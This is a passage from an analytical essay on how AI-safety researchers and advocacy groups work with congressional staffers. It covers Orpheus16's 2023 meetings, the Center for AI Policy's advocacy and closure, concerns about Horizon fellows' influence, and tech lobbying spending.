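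Staffers' politics matter as well as their seniority. Furnas's dissertation, *Outsourced Congress* (2020), examines Congress's reliance on outside organizations for policy information. It uses surveys of congressional staffers from 2017 and 2019 to study which sources they trust and use. In one survey experiment, staffers said how likely they would be to meet a particular person, use that person's information and side with the person when advising their boss. Another experiment varied the source and content of a white paper.

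Furnas argued that staffers' own ideology distorts the information that reaches members. Within each party, a staffer's ideology was only weakly correlated with their member's. A researcher who prepares for a meeting by studying the member's voting record may therefore misjudge the staffer who will decide whether to pass the information on.

The parties also use different research. An analysis in *Science* of 25 years of policy documents from congressional committees and think tanks found very little overlap between the studies that Democrats and Republicans cite, according to The Journalist's Resource. Even if a researcher answered both parties' questions accurately for years, each party could use only the answers that suited it.

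### Meetings about AI in 2023

The most detailed account of this work in AI is *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by the pseudonymous Orpheus16, who was working on AI governance projects at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. It describes the 50 to 70 meetings Orpheus16 held with congressional staffers in May and June 2023.

Orpheus16 had done little policy work before and got the meetings by sending a short email to technology staffers. Many replied because AI was in the news and few of them knew much about it. They wanted to know what a large language model was and how many companies were building the most advanced systems, and were grateful to anyone who would explain. Most were legislative assistants or legislative correspondents, who had the least time to research these questions themselves.

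Many staffers also asked whether Orpheus16 had draft legislation, particularly for a proposal to license advanced AI systems. Orpheus16 had none, and later thought that bringing some would have made staffers take the proposal more seriously. A one-page summary would also have been more useful than the paper of more than 20 pages Orpheus16 had helped write.

About 10 percent of the offices were thinking of introducing an AI bill or playing a central part in someone else's. Orpheus16 counted about four staffers who cared a lot about extinction risk from AI and could help move legislation. A minority of staffers kept sending questions, introduced Orpheus16 to colleagues or wanted to work together on proposals. Orpheus16 thought most of the trip's benefit came from finding these people.

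This is close to what Hall and Deardorff would have predicted. Few staffers needed persuading. Many already found it plausible that AI could be catastrophic, and some were worried, but they had around a hundred other priorities and no plans to work on it, though they were glad that someone else was. Persuading them further would have achieved little unless it also freed up their time. Only the few offices already planning to legislate could make real use of a researcher.

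All of this is one person's impression, and Orpheus16 warned that it was hard to tell how the meetings had gone because staffers are polite to visitors as part of their job. Orpheus16 didn't name a bill that the meetings had changed. There was also no comparison group, so some of the interested offices might have found another adviser within weeks even without the meetings.

Conditions have also changed since then. In a later review of the conversation, Orpheus16 wrote that telling policymakers that AI matters for national security had become less useful because most had accepted it. Orpheus16 instead recommended clear explanations of specific dangers, draft legislative text, and memos with specific requests for particular agencies. Samuel Hammond's experience suggests that some offices still need help with the basics, and a researcher can explain their options. But an office that has already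 chosen an option will probably want help writing the bill.

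## Does the approach give up impact to keep access?

Researchers who only answer questions may never ask Congress for the laws they think it needs. Some people in AI safety say the advice to be a resource encourages this, because it teaches researchers to protect their access rather than use it. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) is the closest thing to a test of whether a group that asks for laws loses access. This advocacy group openly asked Congress for strict AI laws from 2023 until it ran out of money in 2025. According to its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, staffers kept asking CAIP for advice anyway.

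### The case for asking sooner

The complaint is mostly about incentives. Access to a congressional office achieves nothing by itself, and asking the office for something can put that access at risk. If employers and colleagues judge researchers by whom they know on Capitol Hill, researchers will tend to put off asking and keep waiting for a better moment.

Whether waiting makes sense depends on how likely a request is to end the relationship. Suppose a researcher wants an office to strengthen a bill. A request today has a 5 percent chance of working. After an AI disaster it would have a 40 percent chance, and the researcher sees a 30 percent chance of such a disaster while the staffer is still in the job. Staying on good terms is therefore worth a 12 percent chance of success, provided the researcher would make the request after the disaster. If asking now carries a 20 percent risk of losing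 access to the office, it adds 5 percentage points to the chance of success and subtracts 2.4, so the researcher should ask. If the risk is 50 percent, asking subtracts 6 points and waiting is slightly better.

Orpheus16, who met congressional staffers in 2023, thought AI safety people in Washington were too cautious. Orpheus16 consulted 10 to 20 people in AI governance before going, and one prominent person said outright not to do it. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* describes a culture that discouraged "high-directness advocacy", meaning telling people what you believe rather than what they want to hear. Orpheus16 was cautious too, and usually mentioned loss of control over AI only as one of several dangers. In hindsight, Orpheus16 would have emphasized it more.

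Orpheus16 worried that the field would give power and money to people who "play the game", gain influence and never use it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this is happening, because some of the work is secret and a good relationship may have only a small chance of mattering. Orpheus16 wanted people to state their policy goals, wins and losses more openly, but conceded that some of them would lose influence by being fully direct.

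A commenter on Green-Lowe's 2025 fundraising appeal predicted that when advocates finally speak up, "nobody will listen because we got there by being quiet". A staffer who has known someone for years as a neutral expert might well feel misled if that person suddenly demanded strict regulation. But that problem comes from hiding a view, and researchers can tell staffers what they think early on without pressing for anything.

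Green-Lowe argues that good policy ideas do not spread unaided, because staffers have so little time. In a rough calculation, Green-Lowe assumed that a hard-working staffer works 3,000 hours a year and divided those hours among six policy areas, 20 topics in each area and 25 proposals on each topic. That leaves 25 hours a year for AI and one hour for any single AI proposal, which interruptions reduce to 20 or 30 minutes. A former CAIP employee later misread this estimate, giving 20 to 30 minutes as the time for AI as a whole.

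Staffers' attention is divided. *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026) reported that no House member appeared to directly employ anyone who worked only on AI, though one was about to hire a fellow to do so. It is unrealistic to assume equal shares, however, since a staffer may spend weeks on a bill the office is writing and no time on the other proposals.

Green-Lowe also estimated from websites and LinkedIn profiles that US AI governance had the equivalent of about 200 full-time researchers and 56 advocates, or 3.6 researchers per advocate. Many of the classifications were snap judgments, and Green-Lowe did not publish the list. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) gives the same ratio, but the figure probably comes from Green-Lowe rather than a second estimate. The right ratio is also debatable. Green-Lowe compared the field to a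 building crew with more surveyors than carpenters, which assumes that the field already knows what policies to advocate.

All this is a better argument against publishing papers and hoping Congress reads them than against being a resource. A researcher who answers a staffer's question already has the staffer's attention. The answer may also change a bill, so access can be useful even to a researcher who never asks for anything.

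### Reasons to wait

A researcher who asks for a policy early may ask for the wrong one. *Position: Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (2024) warns that badly designed rules, including mandatory registration and approval before release, could burden research and favor large AI companies without making products safe. CAIP's main proposal, which was of this type, would have required private audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a new government office block a release if the audit was inadequate.

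Green-Lowe chose to focus on Congress partly because it rarely repeals its laws, which makes a good law more valuable but a bad one harder to get rid of. The former CAIP employee suggested that critics could ask for an expiry date or a requirement that Congress renew the law, which would limit the damage but not prevent it.

Advocacy can also make an issue partisan. CAIP tried to avoid this by building relationships with both parties, and its former employee argued that AI would become political whatever safety advocates did. So far, support for strict rules isn't limited to one party. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reported that more than 60 figures loyal to President Trump had signed a letter asking him to examine and approve the most powerful new models before release. But it also reported an accusation that the AI safety movement had hired Republican-connected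 lobbyists "to provide them cover", so people can still doubt the motives of advocates who work with both parties.

Another reason to wait is that trust has to exist before a policy window opens. Green-Lowe agreed, and CAIP's long-term plan depended on having allies in Congress when a disaster or near-disaster made strict laws possible. Trust alone would not have been enough in spring 2023, when Congress was alarmed about AI. Green-Lowe thought the movement had wasted that opportunity because it had neither a concrete policy to offer nor a political network to support one.

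In September 2026, a bipartisan group of House members told their leaders that Congress had "a singular opportunity" to respond to "warning shots" from AI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026). CAIP had been preparing for this kind of moment, but it no longer existed by then. Waiting for an opportunity depends on the researcher's employer surviving until one comes.

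### What happened to the Center for AI Policy

In a little under two years, CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional staff. Green-Lowe wrote that it met most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter, but at that pace 406 meetings would cover only about 50 offices. Senior staffers, including legislative directors and committee lawyers, "routinely" contacted CAIP for its opinion or advice. Several offices invited it to suggest additions to defense and spending bills, and it submitted 15 proposals.

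Three offices accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills. Some of the edits gave a safety office more power and protected safety officials' financial independence. None of the bills passed, which Green-Lowe blamed on an unusually unproductive Congress.

This counts against the belief that making requests ends access. CAIP told offices that it wanted binding rules, and some still treated it as a source of advice. However, the evidence comes from an appeal for donations, and Green-Lowe did not name the offices because that would have breached their confidence. Offices that disliked CAIP's requests could have stopped replying, and we couldn't tell how many did from the total number of meetings. CAIP's team also included three people with at least a decade of experience in or around Congress, who may have kept access that a researcher making the same requests would have lost.

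CAIP's record doesn't show that asking works either. Three edits did not change the law because the bills died, and the offices might have made similar changes without CAIP. The former employee, who strongly supported CAIP's work, wrote of its impact that "we don't really know".

CAIP, too, gave up some directness to keep offices listening, by limiting what it asked for. When its staff raised a ban or pause on developing superintelligence, they got "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting", but when they proposed mandatory audits, they were invited back. Its access seems to have depended more on what it asked for than on whether it made requests at all. Green-Lowe thought an enforceable worldwide moratorium would probably protect people better, but saw no way for CAIP to help bring one about.

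In other ways CAIP behaved like a resource. It organized expert panels on subjects staffers already cared about, such as AI and education, and told offices what other groups thought of its proposals. Its former employee said the aim of direct work with staffers was to become a "trusted resource". Because CAIP combined help with requests, its record cannot show what either would have achieved alone.

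CAIP's reputation fell among its funders. In 2024, several donors had written six-figure checks after a half-hour call. In 2025, it needed about $1.6 million a year to keep its team of ten, and major AI safety funders turned it down. Some told Green-Lowe that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer. According to the former employee, CAIP had also hired too quickly, and two founding members had left early after disagreements about its direction.

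These mistakes make it hard to say whether funders were punishing directness. But Orpheus16 had also met resistance from colleagues in AI governance, while the staffers were mostly friendly. If researchers are too slow to ask for things, their employers and funders may be the reason, rather than Congress.

### Can neutral help conceal influence?

Other critics think apparently neutral experts have too much influence. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported on the fellows the Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed in Congress. Horizon fellows worked on AI or biosecurity for Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were working most closely with Schumer on AI legislation. Another worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing advanced AI.

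Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. It had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that a licensing system would entrench such companies because few others could comply. Open Philanthropy replied that the rules would raise costs for the largest developers and so help smaller ones.

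Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where fellows came from. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and did not direct fellows to particular offices. However, in a 2022 document found by Politico, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview.

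Politico showed who paid for the fellows and where they worked, but it did not identify a provision that a fellow had written to suit a funder. Later reporting has not identified one either. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* found that Good Ventures, another organization run by Moskovitz and Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. It also noted that Senator Jim Banks hosted a Horizon fellow before introducing the GAIN AI Act, which would give US customers priority for advanced chips. Banks's office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

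Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it takes no policy positions and that host organizations direct the fellows' work. Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republican offices in Congress and six with Democratic ones, and some fellows had published essays criticizing apocalyptic arguments about AI. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the next group, with fellows choosing which hosts to pursue, hosts supervising them and Horizon paying their salaries.

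That reasonably answers the suspicion that Horizon gives its fellows orders, but a funder can influence Congress without giving any. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, most of the early fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, two fields in which Open Philanthropy worried about catastrophes. An office that gets a free biosecurity expert will probably do more on biosecurity, however neutral the expert is. Lessig feared that lobbyists' help would shift Congress's work in the same way.

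The influence can also last. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favorable review for donors, says that every fellow who had finished the program stayed in policy or public service. Supporters see this as the purpose of the fellowship, since Congress lacks technical staff. The Washington Examiner saw it as showing how Horizon's influence could outlast the placements.

The most direct attempt to change the law in Politico's article came from a researcher outside Congress. In an April 2023 email, Jeff Alstott of RAND, a think tank with large Open Philanthropy grants, wrote that he had shared a detailed AI licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He asked the email's recipients to keep the document off the public internet, which RAND said was because it was unfinished. The staffers knew what Alstott was proposing, but outside experts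 could not easily challenge it, as with Moss's private memos.

Both groups of critics could be right. A researcher who never makes a request may achieve little of what they want, while the funder who chose the subject still affects what Congress works on. Researchers would answer much of the second complaint by telling staffers who pays for their work and what they themselves think.

### Expertise against votes and money

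Members of Congress also have to think about voters, campaign money and companies with large lobbying teams. Transformer reports that in 2025 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying, Google spent $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million. Those totals cover every issue the companies lobby on, not just AI. Max Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, writes that six of the largest technology companies have one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. That would be about 350 lobbyists, compared with two at CAIP.

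Some of the money goes into elections through Leading the Future, an AI-focused super PAC, which is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections independently of candidates. It supports overriding state AI laws and has endorsed several House Democrats. In April, *COALITION LETTER* (2026), from the Tech Oversight Project and 13 other groups, urged those Democrats to disavow the endorsement. Researchers at a 501(c)(3) can explain what overriding state laws would do, but their organization can't endorse candidates. CAIP, as a 501(c)(4), endorsed two. One of them, Representative Tom Kean Jr., later questioned AI company chiefs in a letter that echoed CAIP's candidate survey.

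The evidence that constituents can change votes is more direct than the evidence that experts can. In an experiment in Michigan, contact from constituents made state legislators 12 percent more likely to support a bill, and a similar study in New Hampshire found a 20 percent increase. In a survey of congressional staffers, about 70 percent said that fewer than 50 personal messages could be enough for an undecided member to consider acting. But state legislators hear from far fewer people than members of Congress do, and a member who considers acting may still decide not to. Personal messages probably also work better than form letters.

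Constituents matter to experts' credibility too. Congressional offices pointedly asked CAIP which part of the public it represented, and it lost credibility when it had no good answer. It responded by organizing students from 25 colleges. When someone asked what would make a pause on advanced AI acceptable in Congress, Green-Lowe guessed that it would take protests on the scale of those against the Vietnam War, which helping staffers with their questions could not replace.

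Expertise is more useful for checking what companies tell Congress. According to Transformer, company-sponsored briefings fill the gap when offices lack technical knowledge, and they favor the companies' interests. Kevin Kosar thinks it helps to have a broker who can show legislators "what they're not being told". A researcher can do that without asking them for anything. But a member who learns what a briefing left out may still side with the company if no voters are pressing the other way.

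### Dividing the work

Research groups could answer questions from any office while advocacy groups make requests, organize constituents and endorse candidates. Advocates already specialize to some extent. Green-Lowe left moderate bills, such as funding for voluntary standards, mostly to Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy so that CAIP could concentrate on mandatory audits. Advocates might also get research to more offices, since the senior staffers Kirshenbaum interviewed tend to call lobbyists before academics.

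The arrangement fails if nobody pays for the advocacy. The former CAIP employee estimated that between 1 and 15 percent of AI safety funding goes to direct advocacy, a wide range that suggests the true share is poorly known. After CAIP closed, the employee knew of no other advocacy group still developing comprehensive AI safety legislation. Staffers may also reasonably doubt that the research and the advocacy are separate if the same few donors pay for both.

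Researchers may also assume that someone else will make a request when nobody will. The Nucleic Acid Screening Act, introduced in 2024, would have provided $5 million to develop customer checks for companies that sell synthetic DNA, which terrorists might use to make a weapon designed with AI. Green-Lowe considered it relatively uncontroversial, yet CAIP was the only organization listed as endorsing it. Other groups may have helped the sponsors privately. But a public endorsement would have fit within most research charities' lobbying limits, and supporting such a modest bill probably would not have reduced their access much.
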